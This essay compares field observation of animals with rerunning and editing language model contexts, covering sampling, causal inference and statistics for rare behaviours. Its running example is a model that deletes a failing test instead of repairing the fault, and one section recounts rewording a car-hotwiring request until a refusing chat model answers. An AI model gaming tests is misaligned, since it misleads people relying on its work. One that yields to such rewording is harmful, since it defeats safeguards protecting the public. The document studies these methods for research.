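# Cheap reruns and full access: how observing a language model differs from observing animals in the field

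## How do field observers study animals, and what kind of subject is a language model?

Field observation means recording what a subject does in its usual surroundings while disturbing it as little as possible. Naturalists have studied wild animals this way since the nineteenth century, and they developed its rules for subjects that nobody can copy or rewind. A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train these programs on enormous collections of writing, and people now use them to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Models often do things their makers did not plan, so some researchers now observe them much as naturalists observe animals. But researchers can also copy a model and rerun it from the same starting point.

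Between November 2021 and July 2022, observers in Kibale National Park, Uganda, saw chimpanzees put flying insects on their own open wounds five times and on another chimpanzee's once (Kolff, Acosta Flórez and colleagues, *Insect applications to open wounds by chimpanzees in the wild*, 2025). Nobody can recreate that one case to find out whether the chimpanzee acted out of care, curiosity or misdirected habit. The observers can keep watching or look at other populations, such as the one in Loango National Park, Gabon, where chimpanzees had put insects on their own wounds 19 times and on others' wounds 3 times, according to *Active self-treatment of a facial wound with a biologically active plant*.

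Suppose a researcher gives a language model some faulty software to repair, and the model deletes the failing test instead of fixing the fault. The researcher still has all the text the model was working from at that moment. In one morning, she sends the text back a hundred times and finds that the model deletes the test in eleven runs, repairs the fault in eighty and does something else in nine. That afternoon she removes a sentence about a deadline and sends the text another hundred times. A primatologist can't repeat a moment in the field, either exactly or with one detail changed.

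### What the field observer is up against

A field observer can't repeat an observation under identical conditions, because the weather, the animal's hunger, its company and the events of that morning never combine in quite the same way again. She sees the animal only from outside and has to infer what is happening inside it. Her presence may change the behavior she came to study. Her time is also limited, because she can follow only one animal at a time and misses what the others do.

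The best-known way to deal with limited observation time is a set of rules for choosing which animals to record and when. Altmann (1974), in *Observational Study of Behavior*, started from the point that an observer who cannot record everything is taking a sample, even if she does not notice herself choosing it. The most common field record consists of notes on whatever catches the observer's eye, which Altmann called ad libitum sampling. Such notes can overrepresent behaviour that is easy to notice. If they show more aggression by males than by females, male aggression may simply be easier to see. Altmann's own baboon data showed a peak in social behaviour around midday. She suspected that the observers had tended to take their midday break when little was happening, so they had recorded midday mostly when the baboons were active.

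Some field workers had tried to adjust their counts for how often each animal was in view, but this does not reliably correct them, because an animal's visibility can depend on what it is doing. A low-ranking male may be as visible as his superiors except when he hides to mate, and a long chase may bring into the open two animals that usually keep out of sight. Altmann preferred to define the research question before choosing a sampling rule. For example, "Are males more aggressive than females?" could mean that males spend more of the day fighting or that they start more fights, and each meaning requires different records.

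In focal-animal sampling, the observer watches one individual for a set period and records every instance of the behaviours under study, along with how long the animal was in view, which yields rates and durations. In scan sampling, the observer looks over the whole group at fixed times and notes what each member is doing, which yields the share of time that animals give to each activity. Altmann and her husband needed 45 to 60 seconds to scan about 40 baboons. Another common method records only whether a behaviour occurred during an interval, and Altmann lists no recommended uses for it. She gives ad libitum notes a limited role, as a source of ideas and a record of rare but important events.

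Altmann thought of these choices as controls. An experimenter rules out rival explanations by manipulating the animals, but a field observer can rule out some of them just by deciding in advance where to look. She distinguished internal validity, how well a study supports its conclusions about the animals in the sample, from external validity, how far those conclusions hold for other animals and settings. Laboratory work had usually emphasized internal validity and neglected external validity, while field work had done the opposite.

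Field researchers usually reduce the disturbance they cause by habituating the animals, which means turning up day after day until the animals treat them as a neutral part of the habitat. Habituation takes at least two to five years for great apes and between five months and two years for baboons, according to *Risk perception and terrestriality in primates*. Sometimes it takes longer. At Gombe in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall began studying chimpanzees in 1960, researchers started to habituate a second community in the 1980s and could watch most of its members from 20 to 30 metres only by the mid-1990s. Attempts with a third community failed, according to *Impact of Simian Immunodeficiency Virus Infection on Chimpanzee Population Dynamics*.

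Even habituated animals may still react to observers. Members of one habituated group of chacma baboons reacted to observers as they would to a serious social threat, and some tolerated people much better than others, according to *Intolerant baboons avoid observer proximity, creating biased inter-individual association patterns*. Because the less tolerant baboons keep away from observers, an observer who notes which baboons sit together gets a skewed picture of their friendships. *Habituation is not neutral or equal* cites a similar result for reef fish, which had more cleaning interactions in front of an unattended camera than in front of a diver.

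Field workers keep long records of known individuals to help them interpret events that happen only once. The most famous records come from Gombe, where researchers have followed chimpanzees on an average of 297 days a year since 1973, according to *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*. Two observers stay with one animal for the day, noting its group and location every 15 minutes, its feeding continuously and all its social interactions. *Sex differences in health burdens across the lifespan in wild chimpanzees* reports that they try to follow most adults at least once a month. That comes to about a dozen days a year for each adult. They recognise every chimpanzee in the main study community and know its maternal relatives for as many as four generations, according to *Sex Differences in Wild Chimpanzee Behavior Emerge during Infancy*. So when a male does something odd,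 they already know his age, rank, mother and past behaviour. The record is not free of human influence, though, because the researchers also handed out bananas at a feeding station from 1963 to 2000, as *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* notes.

Observers can answer some questions without recording how often a behaviour occurs. In 1960 Goodall saw chimpanzees use sticks to get termites out of their mounds, at a time when most scientists thought that only humans used tools. According to the magazine Asterisk, she met with scepticism at first. But she did not have to know how often chimpanzees use tools to show that they use them at all.

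### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with a program that does arithmetic on them. Training sets the weights, and conversations with the model do not ordinarily change them.

The program handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. All the text that the model has in front of it when it produces the next piece is its context. That includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the results of any tools that the model has used and everything the model has itself written so far. The program works through the context in many layers of arithmetic. The numbers that it computes on the way are the activations, and at the end it has a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

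pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5 the favourite pulls ahead, with 0.87 against 0.12 and 0.02. At 2 the field closes up, to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

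The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1 to choose the token. At a temperature of 1, it picks the first token if the number is below 0.67, the second if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third if it is higher. A draw of 0.7 therefore gives the second token, but at a temperature of 0.5 the same draw gives the first. Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed produces the same series of draws.

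The program adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the procedure. One unlikely draw near the start therefore changes the input to every later step, and two runs from the same text can end up very different. In *First Cloth* (2026), a record of one short writing session with a model, the most probable next word after "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," was "working", with a log-probability of −1.88. That is a probability of about 15%, so even the most probable word would not appear next in about 85 runs out of 100. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, called such models "multiverse generators" and kept the diverging continuations of a text as a tree.

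A base model has learned only to continue documents. If you give it the first half of a recipe or a quarrel, it will probably write the rest. The assistants that most people know begin as base models. Developers then reward and penalise their answers until they reply as a steady, helpful character by default. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* describes this process for general readers. Many recent assistants also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the prompts, the model's output, its tool calls and their results.

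The extra training can also make a model much more repetitive. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* compared two versions of GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released in 2020. When asked for a random number, the older version gave different answers across tries, and sometimes no number at all. The newer version, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, nearly always answered 63 at the same temperature, and most of the exceptions were 66. When the request was worded differently, it settled on some other number. So the spread among a hundred reruns depends on the model's training and the exact prompt as well as the temperature. A researcher who gets the same answer every time may have learned only how the model responds to that particular wording.

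### What a researcher can do to a run

Each run of a language model comes from a file of weights, an input text and a series of random draws that select the output tokens. A researcher can in principle keep all three, which makes seven operations possible.

| Operation | What the researcher does | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Run the same weights in many places at once. | Paid access is enough for parallel runs; keeping a copy takes the weights. |
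| Reset | Go back to an empty context or to a saved point, so that the model retains nothing of what followed. | Paid access |
| Resample | Run the same model again from the same text with fresh randomness. | Paid access |
| Exact replay | Rerun a recorded run so that it comes out the same, token for token. | Usually the weights and control of the machine; some services accept a seed but promise no identical output. |
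| Edit | Change part of the context and run the model on from there. | Paid access for prompts; services differ on whether a user may rewrite the model's own earlier words. |
| Read activations | Record the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes text. | The weights |
| Steer | Change activations during a run to see how the output changes. | The weights |

Paid access means sending text to a model on somebody else's computers and paying by the amount of text. An observer can do a lot this way. The program *textile* lets a user branch conversations with Claude, Gemini, Llama and other models through an online service, without having their weights. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then carry out every operation in the table. If a company keeps its weights private, only its own staff and the outsiders it admits can read the model's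 activations or steer it.

### Where the comparison with field work came from

People were branching language model runs before anyone described the practice as field work. Starting in 2020, the pseudonymous writer janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, at first through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on the model. Pressing "retry" produced a different continuation each time, and many of the alternatives seemed worth keeping. janus then built Loom, a tool that generates several continuations of the same text, shows them as branches of a tree and lets the user choose which to pursue.

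janus wanted good writing and a feel for the model, and followed the branches that looked promising. That puts Loom's trees close to Altmann's ad libitum notes, with the added problem that the person at the keyboard selects what happens next as well as what goes into the notebook. The author of Astral Codex Ten was frank about this when he showed readers a story whose characters seem to grasp that they exist only on a page. He called it a "rigged demo". janus had picked among branches for a long time and chosen a favourite, and he had then quoted the best parts. The story proves that GPT-3 could produce such a passage, but it gives no idea how often.

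janus also noticed that the watcher gets into the data. People with a theory about the model let it colour everything they type, janus told Asterisk, and "this will infect the model". A baboon can at least move away from the person with the notebook. A model has the researcher's words in its context, and it computes its reply from them.

In December 2023, *Studying The Alien Mind* (Feuillade--Montixi, 2023) argued for making field observation a method for studying language models. It began with two traditions in the study of animals. Experimenters such as Ivan Pavlov and B. F. Skinner controlled as many conditions as they could and tested particular hypotheses. Field workers such as Goodall intervened far less and observed as much as possible, but they risked seeing what they expected to see. Each tradition needs the other. For example, the biologist David Mech found that the dominance hierarchies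 of captive wolves did not exist among wild ones. Feuillade--Montixi thought that research on language models had plenty of experiments but too little field work, partly because researchers were afraid of reading too much into what models do.

With animals, observing a behaviour and testing an idea about it are separate tasks. An experimenter cannot simply repeat a trial on the same animal with one detail changed, since the animal may remember the first trial. Experimenters instead divide their animals into groups and test variations they planned beforehand. By then, most of the circumstances of the original event are lost because nobody recorded them. Saving a language model's context, the text that led up to a behaviour, removes much of this difficulty. A researcher can return to that text, change one detail, run the model again, then go back and change another. Each variation starts from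 something she actually observed. She can therefore test hypotheses during the field work itself, making interventions (deliberate changes to one factor to see what else changes) within minutes of an observation. Developers can also study how a behaviour arose by saving copies of a model at several stages of its training, or by training it with and without certain examples.

Feuillade--Montixi's worked example starts from a chat model that is supposed to refuse illegal advice. The researcher asks how to hotwire a car and rewrites the request until a version gets an answer. She then varies that version by moving the scene to another remote place or to somewhere not remote, making the speaker more or less panicked, and lengthening or shortening the text. She begins to see that the prompt works better the more it resembles a real emergency, that longer prompts tend to do better, and that some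 kinds of illegal advice are easier to get than others. Each pattern suggests the next change to try, and all of this fits into one session. The method is a quick way to find out which variables a large experiment should include, and Feuillade--Montixi did not offer it as a replacement for such experiments.

This is a convincing account of where hypotheses can come from, but the example is weak evidence about chat models because it comes without counts. Every token involves a random draw, so one refusal after one edit may be chance. A longer prompt also usually contains more about the emergency, so the example can't separate the effect of length from that of realism. On the page for the series, now called *Large Language Model Ethology*, Feuillade--Montixi explained that 80% of it had not been posted, though the field studies had continued.

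*Studying The Alien Mind* also warns against tests that suit the tester better than the subject. Scientists once believed that humans recognised faces far better than other primates did, but they had tested the other primates mostly on human faces. Feuillade--Montixi saw the same mistake in studies that ask a model whether it agrees with a political or religious statement and treat the reply as its conviction. A suitable prompt can get a model to take on almost any character, so a researcher has to work out whether a finding applies to the model or to the character it took on in that context.

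In principle, a researcher can control the context, the model version and the sampling settings, and others can repeat the work. But a result that repeats perfectly in one setting may still fail in another, and Feuillade--Montixi suggested that it might be better to limit a study's conclusions to the settings it tested. Researchers who have only paid access also have less control, because the company may change the weights without warning or alter the context in ways they never see. A difference between Monday's runs and Friday's may then have nothing to do with the researcher's edit to the prompt.

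## When does watching a model become an experiment?

The researcher whose model deleted a failing test reran the same text in the morning, then reran it without the deadline sentence in the afternoon. Most scientists would call the first rerun observation and the second an experiment, although she did almost the same thing at the keyboard both times.

### Where the old line runs

Around 1830 the English astronomer John Herschel, in *Preliminary Discourse on the Study of Natural Philosophy*, drew a distinction that still works fairly well. People observe when they notice facts as they occur, without trying to make them more frequent or to vary the circumstances. They experiment when they set in motion causes they control, deliberately vary the combinations and note what follows. Herschel thought that the two differed in degree rather than kind, and suggested the terms "passive and active observation".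 He compared observing to hearing a tale told slowly and in pieces, when the listener often learns too late which part deserved attention, and experimenting to cross-examining a witness who is still in the room. He thought people knew so little about volcanoes and earthquakes because these are rare and beyond anyone's control. Astronomers couldn't control the sky either, but they could look at it every clear night and had slowly made progress.

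In *A System of Logic*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill denied that there was any logical difference between observation and experiment. To find out what causes what, an investigator has to vary the circumstances. She can either find a suitable case in nature or make one, and the case is equally valuable either way. In practice, though, someone who makes a case usually knows what else was present. Mill suggested that people would have learned little about electricity from thunderstorms alone.

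Mill gave the human mind as an example of something nobody could make. A mind always comes with a body and a mass of circumstances that no observer can list. A language model is easier to study in this respect, because researchers can copy it and keep the text that a run started from. But the training that shaped the model may be as hard to survey as a person's childhood.

Mill also saw that experiments can run only from cause to effect. Someone who finds that silver chloride has turned black has to compare cases until she notices that light reached all of them. This shows only that light came first each time. To prove that light is the cause, she has to expose fresh silver chloride and watch it darken. A researcher surprised by a language model usually starts from an effect too. If the model has deleted a test, the researcher has to look back through the text for something that might have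 led to the deletion, then change it and rerun the model to see whether it still deletes the test.

In 1865, the French physiologist Claude Bernard attacked the idea that observers are passive and experimenters active. A doctor who travels to other regions to check a hunch about a disease is active, but he changes nothing. The American surgeon William Beaumont studied digestion for years through a hole that a gunshot had left in a man's stomach, which a physiologist would otherwise have had to cut himself. Bernard reserved the word "experimenter" for people who vary what they study, but he thought comparing the altered case with the normal one mattered most. When a nerve in the face is severed, a physiologist can learn as much from the resulting paralysis if the cut came from a sabre as if a surgeon made it.

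In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking complained that philosophers of science wrote too much about theories and too little about what people do in laboratories. People learn to see through a microscope partly by acting on what is under it, such as by injecting a cell and watching the result. Hacking also argued that experimenters create many of the phenomena they study, which would hardly exist in a pure form without the apparatus. This matters for language models because researchers often put them in situations that no ordinary user would set up.

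The arguments so far involve three activities that are easily confused: disturbing the subject, controlling its conditions, and comparing cases that differ in one factor. Only comparison shows whether one thing made a difference to another. A tourist who startles a troop of baboons disturbs them without learning what causes anything, and a zookeeper controls an animal's food, light and company all year without running an experiment. Comparison is also possible without disturbance or control. If a software fault drops the deadline sentence from half of a company's sessions at random, anyone who reads the records can compare the two halves and learn what the sentence does, even though nobody meant to run an experiment.

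### Experiments in the wild

Popular accounts often associate watching animals with the field and testing them with the laboratory. Faunalytics' *Why Watching Animals Matters More Than Testing Them*, a summary for animal advocates of a scientific article, contrasts Konrad Lorenz, who built his ideas from watching geese, with B. F. Skinner, who put rats in boxes and counted how often they pressed a lever. There is a good argument for watching first. Early experimenters scored rats as aggressive if they stood upright after an electric shock, but later researchers found that the posture had more to do with defence.

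But Lorenz experimented too. In the 1930s he and Niko Tinbergen studied how a greylag goose uses her bill to roll a stray egg back into the nest. When they took the egg away mid-roll, the goose kept drawing her bill towards the nest with nothing under it. Tinbergen later put wooden dummy eggs of various colours, shapes and sizes by the nests of gulls to find out which features made the birds treat an object as an egg.

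Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth did something similar with sound in the late 1970s, among wild vervet monkeys in Amboseli National Park, Kenya. Vervets have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They tend to run up a tree when they hear a leopard call, look up or dive into a bush when they hear an eagle call, and look at the ground around them when they hear a snake call. An observer who only watched couldn't tell whether the monkeys were responding to the call or to a predator they had seen themselves. Cheney and Seyfarth hid a loudspeaker and played recorded calls when no predator was around. The monkeys still tended to respond in the way that suited the call, and playing longer or louder calls made little difference.

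In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward set out the conditions a change must meet to count as an intervention on a cause, which the playbacks illustrate. The change must alter the supposed cause, here whether a call sounds. It must override whatever normally controls that cause, so that the researchers, rather than a leopard, determine when a call sounds. It must affect the outcome only through that cause, which is a good reason to hide the loudspeaker. And it must not coincide with anything else that affects the outcome, such as a real leopard nearby. These conditions don't require a laboratory or even a human being, so the random software fault could meet them too.

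Editing a prompt easily meets some of these conditions. The researcher decides whether the prompt includes the deadline sentence, regardless of why the user wrote it. But removing the sentence also shortens the prompt, and the length may have its own effect. An unannounced update to the model between the two sets of runs would violate the last condition.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

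The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies them to language models. The first level, association, covers patterns in data that the researcher did nothing to produce. The second, intervention, covers what happens when someone changes part of the system. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened on a particular past occasion if something had been different.

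An example with invented figures shows how association can mislead. Suppose a company keeps records of 1,000 sessions in which its model repaired software.

| Sessions in which the model deleted the test | Hard repairs | Easy repairs | All repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User mentions a deadline | 30 of 150 | 1 of 50 | 31 of 200 (15.5%) |
| User mentions no deadline | 20 of 100 | 14 of 700 | 34 of 800 (4.3%) |

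The model deletes the test more than three times as often when the user mentions a deadline, because users with deadlines brought harder repairs. The rate is 20% for hard repairs and 2% for easy ones, whether or not there is a deadline. Someone could still use mentions of deadlines to predict which sessions will go wrong, but telling users to stop mentioning them wouldn't reduce the deletions.

To intervene, the researcher removes the sentence about the deadline from each of the 200 contexts that mention one, then runs both versions. Each repair is equally hard in both. In this invented case, the two deletion rates would be about the same, and she could drop the idea that deadlines cause deletions.

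Language models have an unusual property here. As long as the weights and settings stay the same, the chances of each reply depend only on the whole context, and it makes no difference whether a user or a researcher supplied it. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks something that an investigator sets rather than finds,

P(output | context) = P(output | do(context))

So a researcher who sends a user's saved text back to the model recreates the situation, at least for the next stretch of output. A primatologist who staged a leopard attack could never be sure of that. But the equation holds only for the context as a whole. When the researcher asks about one part of it, such as the deadline sentence, she faces the problem in the table again, because texts with that sentence also differ in other ways from texts without it. The equation is also of little use to her if the company adds text that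 she can't see.

A counterfactual question is about one particular run. If the model deleted the test on Tuesday, would it still have done so had the deadline sentence been missing and every random draw been the same? Running the edited text with fresh randomness can't answer this because, as Ravfogel and colleagues stress, an intervention yields only new samples. Suppose removing the sentence cuts deletions from 11% of runs to 4%. The sentence then matters on average, but Tuesday's run might have ended in a deletion anyway. To find out, a researcher needs the random draws behind that run or a way to infer them.

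### Sorting the operations

The three activities now give a way to classify what researchers do with models.

| Operation | Does the researcher affect a run? | Who or what sets the conditions? | Does she compare cases that differ in one factor? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs of ordinary use | No | Users and the company | Only if the logs happen to contain such cases | Observation |
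| Write a prompt and read the reply | Yes, she starts it | The researcher | No | Observation of a staged situation |
| Resample an unchanged context | She starts new runs | The saved text | No | Repeated observation under fixed conditions |
| Edit the context and run both versions | Yes | The researcher | Yes | Experiment |
| Read activations | No, she only records them | Whoever wrote the context | Not by recording alone | Observation with an instrument |
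| Steer | Yes, from inside | The researcher | Yes, if she also runs the model unsteered | Experiment |

Resampling is hard to classify. Observers in Herschel's sense do not try to make facts more frequent, and resampling gave the researcher eleven deletions instead of one. But it didn't change the chance of a deletion in any one run. She took a larger sample of a single situation, as an ornithologist could if the same dawn were repeated a hundred times. She can use this sample to estimate how often the model deletes the test in that situation, but not to tell whether the deadline, the wording of the error message or something else is responsible, because all of them were present in every run.

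After she changes one word, she has two situations that differ only in that word. If the deletion rates then differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference. If the model and its settings are still the same, she can use the morning's runs as the control group without repeating them, even though she made them as plain observations. This fits Bernard's view that a fact becomes part of an experiment when someone draws a comparison with it.

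An experiment needs at least two cases to compare. A researcher who writes a single prompt has only staged a situation and watched what the model does, though inventing the situation may make it feel like an experiment. If she writes ten prompts that differ in ten ways at once, she will see more of what the model can do, but she will have trouble telling which difference mattered.

Steering is plainly an intervention, but it may change more than the researcher intended. Ravfogel and colleagues examined several techniques for altering models and found that changes aimed at gender also altered completions unrelated to gender. A researcher who knows exactly which numbers she changed may therefore still not know which factor she varied.

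### Can anyone just watch a model?

A serious objection to the whole classification is that nobody can purely observe a language model, because every observation begins with an intervention. A baboon goes about its day whether or not a primatologist is there, but a model does nothing until somebody gives it text, and that text influences everything it then produces.

Running a model on a text is not in itself an experiment. Every run needs a text, but the researcher doesn't have to write it, and starting a run is not the same as comparing two runs that differ in one factor. The need for a text is a problem when researchers write all their own prompts and then report what the model "naturally" does, because they have only seen how it responds to those prompts.

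Logs of ordinary use are the best answer to the objection. Users wrote the prompts for their own purposes, and the researcher reads the transcripts after the runs are over, so she can't affect them. In that respect she disturbs her subject less than a field biologist does. The users are part of the model's usual surroundings, much as other chimpanzees are part of a chimpanzee's. But the researcher can't choose what users ask, so a rare situation may never turn up. She can also easily draw the wrong conclusions about causes from logs, as the invented deadline figures show.

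Another answer is to make the prompt as empty as possible. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) wrote 36 short openings with no particular topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", including some that were only punctuation. They gave them to 16 open models from four families, 16,000 times each, and had another model label the subject of every output. The subjects differed by family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models produced programming in 27.1% of cases and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama models leaned towards literature (9.1%). DeepSeek models wrote about religion in 4.6% of cases, against less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. These patterns remained when Kwon and Zou split the openings at random, so they don't depend on a few odd phrases.

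The habits are real, but it's harder to say how far they extend beyond this setup. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the standard wrapping that tells a model which words come from the user and where its own turn begins. With the template in place, a model given "Let's think step by step." would often ask what the user wanted to think through. People normally use chat assistants with the template. Without it, the models write more freely and sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, in 1.9% of outputs for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. So an almost empty prompt is still a set of conditions, and a rather unusual one. The topics a model brings up also don't show what it is good at. GPT-OSS hardly ever brought up law, but Kwon and Zou point out that it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal tests.

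The most ambitious approach is to give a model tools and time but no task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) did this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, running each model three times for ten cycles. After each cycle, the program fed the model's closing note back to it to start the next one, so the model could continue where it had left off. The model could store and search its own notes and message a human operator, who replied briefly and never wrote first. It could not act on anything else.

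Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the model set itself a project and worked through it. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, invented a search algorithm in which ants also leave warning scents, and ended up looking for bugs in a program it could not run. In four runs, the model ran tests on itself. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its own notes. In the other seven, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were projects, all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophy, and Grok 4 produced one run of each kind.

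These patterns may reflect the set-up as well as the models' temperaments, because the models were not quite left alone. The instructions described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", told it to choose proactively what to explore and ended with "Enjoy!", so a model that follows instructions was unlikely to do nothing. The operator's replies also had some influence. When Opus asked what would count as winning their exchange, he replied that it was not an infinite game because he was mortal, and the model went on to write about finitude. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run and o3 only 0.7, so some models got far more human input than others. All the models whose temperature Szeider reported ran at 0.2 or below, where a model nearly always picks the most probable token, so three similar runs are less surprising than they would be at a higher temperature.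 Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, since Grok ran at zero and still varied, but three runs per model are too few to separate a stable tendency from the effect of the set-up.

Later work suggests that the set-up matters a great deal. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed agents in public service settings with files to read and no fixed task. Across ten models, 80.3% of these open-ended runs were idle. Agents read records beyond the introductory files in 96.9% of runs, but they produced a piece of work or chose a task for themselves in only 18.7%. They stated that they needed an instruction in about a third of runs, compared with 1.2% in a bare sandbox without the public service setting. When the researchers assigned a task, agents produced something in 86% of runs and read the relevant files in only half. This is an experiment on unprompted behaviour because the researchers changed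 the surroundings and compared the results.

The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) ran for months, talking to people and to each other on the chat service Discord. They were also almost entirely reactive at first. Their software described each one as a personal assistant that had no independent goals and usually stayed silent when idle. After the researchers changed the system, messages that the agents initiated grew to be the largest share. The original instructions explained at least part of the early behavior, but someone who had watched only the first weeks might have concluded that such agents lack initiative.

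### Natural compared with what?

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about animals. Many now record brain activity in freely moving animals and call the work naturalistic. Nemati, in *What is ‘Natural’ about Naturalistic Neuroscience?*, asks what the work is meant to be naturalistic relative to. Rats have lived alongside people on every continent for so long that it's hard to say what their natural habitat is. Laboratory fruit flies called "wild type" descend from generations of flies bred for the laboratory, and one fly laboratory advises newcomers to try several strains and keep the one that behaves most consistently. A bigger arena may help a study of how fear spreads through a group of rodents but spoil one of how they pass on smells.

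Nemati concludes that studies don't line up on one scale from controlled to wild, and that researchers should say which aims their controls serve. Scientists often see the behaviour they want to study in a laboratory animal only because they have controlled other things. This fits language models well. A near-empty prompt doesn't set a topic the way an exam question does, but it is strange compared with a normal chat. An agent told to explore has no set task, but it has still been told to be busy. Some settings are nevertheless more natural than others. A model that millions of people use has a usual setting, which their logs record. Researchers who want to know what the model does for those people need the logs, because careful prompting in a laboratory can't replace them.

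Naturalists who wanted to see the same event many times under known conditions usually had to set up an artificial version instead of watching the event as it happened. A researcher with a saved context can repeat the event without changing what the user wrote, so repetition and control no longer mark where observation ends. The line between observation and experiment is still where Mill and Bernard put it, although she can cross it in seconds by deleting a word. A thousand runs of one text give a very good estimate of how often the model deletes the test, but to learn why, she still has to change something or find a case where something changed.

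## What do a thousand reruns of one model show?

The six sightings of chimpanzees putting insects on wounds at Kibale are hard to turn into a rate. Calculating one also requires the number of times a chimpanzee left a wound alone, and the observers probably missed many of those. The researcher with the saved text has both numbers, having counted eleven deletions in a hundred runs.

Her best estimate is 11%, but another hundred runs might have given eight deletions or fifteen. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 19%. (Intervals made this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.) If she makes a thousand runs and finds 110 deletions, the interval narrows to about 9% to 13%. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Collecting that much more data in a forest could take years, but she only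 has to pay for the model to generate more text.

The rate measured across the reruns applies to one starting point. A researcher may get a different rate if she starts the reruns partway through the model's reasoning, and so may investigators who rerun a real incident. The weights and settings also have to stay the same throughout.

### Behaviours that seldom appear

Suppose a behaviour has probability p in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that it never appears in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that number has to fall to 0.05, which means

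N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it takes 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A set of 1,000 runs will miss it altogether about 37% of the time.

A researcher can use the same formula when she sees no deletions. If the model never deletes the test in n runs, its deletion rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, because ln(0.05) is about −3. With no deletions in 300 runs, that limit is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of operations. The rule matters at least as much for software that millions of people use. If a similar situation comes up a million times a day, 300 runs without a deletion can't rule out nearly ten thousand deletions a day.

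Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failures a handful of runs can miss. They gave each of 5,694 prompts from a safety test to two small open models, five times in one round and 150 times in a separate round. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe reply roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. With Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63%, while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

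Both results follow from the sample sizes. Five runs of several thousand prompts produce more than 28,000 replies, plenty to estimate the average. But a prompt that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of failing at least once in five runs, compared with 78% in 150. Some of the extra prompts may be on the list only because of labelling errors, since an automated judge decided which replies were unsafe. The judge agreed with a human scorer on 80% of a sample of 200, and one wrong label in 150 is enough to add a prompt to the list.

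A researcher who can't run every prompt 150 times has to choose which ones to run more often. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the five-run results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. For Qwen, the tenth of prompts it ranked riskiest contained about a quarter of the failures that the first round had missed. Picking the prompts most similar to known failures worked nearly as well. Similarly, an ornithologist might spend her extra hours in the kind of wood where someone has already heard the bird she is looking for.

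### Picking the best of a thousand

Being able to rerun a model easily also makes it easy to mislead people. If a model gives a certain reply once in a thousand tries on average, a researcher who runs it a thousand times has a 63% chance of seeing that reply at least once. If she publishes it without the other 999, readers will probably think it is typical. Astral Codex Ten explained how janus had chosen the story about characters on a page, but people often share a striking screenshot without saying how it was chosen.

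Seeing a model do something once is also weaker evidence of an ability than Goodall's sighting of tool use was, because the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token some chance. Unless the settings exclude unlikely tokens, a model can in principle produce any text, even nonsense, so it is nearly always more useful to measure how often it produces a given kind of text.

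To prevent cherry-picking, anyone who shows a sample reply should state how many times she ran the model, how she chose the reply, and which prompts and settings she tried, including those that produced nothing interesting. Printing a few randomly picked replies next to the chosen one also helps.

She should also fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a behaviour occurs on average once in a thousand runs, and she stops as soon as she sees it and reports one case out of the runs so far. If she happens to see it on the fortieth run, she will report a rate of 2.5%, when the true rate is 0.1%. Over many such studies, the reported rates would average almost seven times the true one.

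Trying many prompts causes a similar problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that the cost of collecting data limits how many variations a researcher can try in studies of people. Someone studying a language model can quickly try many wordings, settings and ways of scoring the replies. If she tests twenty edits that make no difference, each at the usual 5% level, she has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. She can check for this quickly by rerunning the edit that seemed to work and reporting only the new runs, whereas the observers at Kibale would have to wait for six more wounds to occur.

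### One repair, a thousand times

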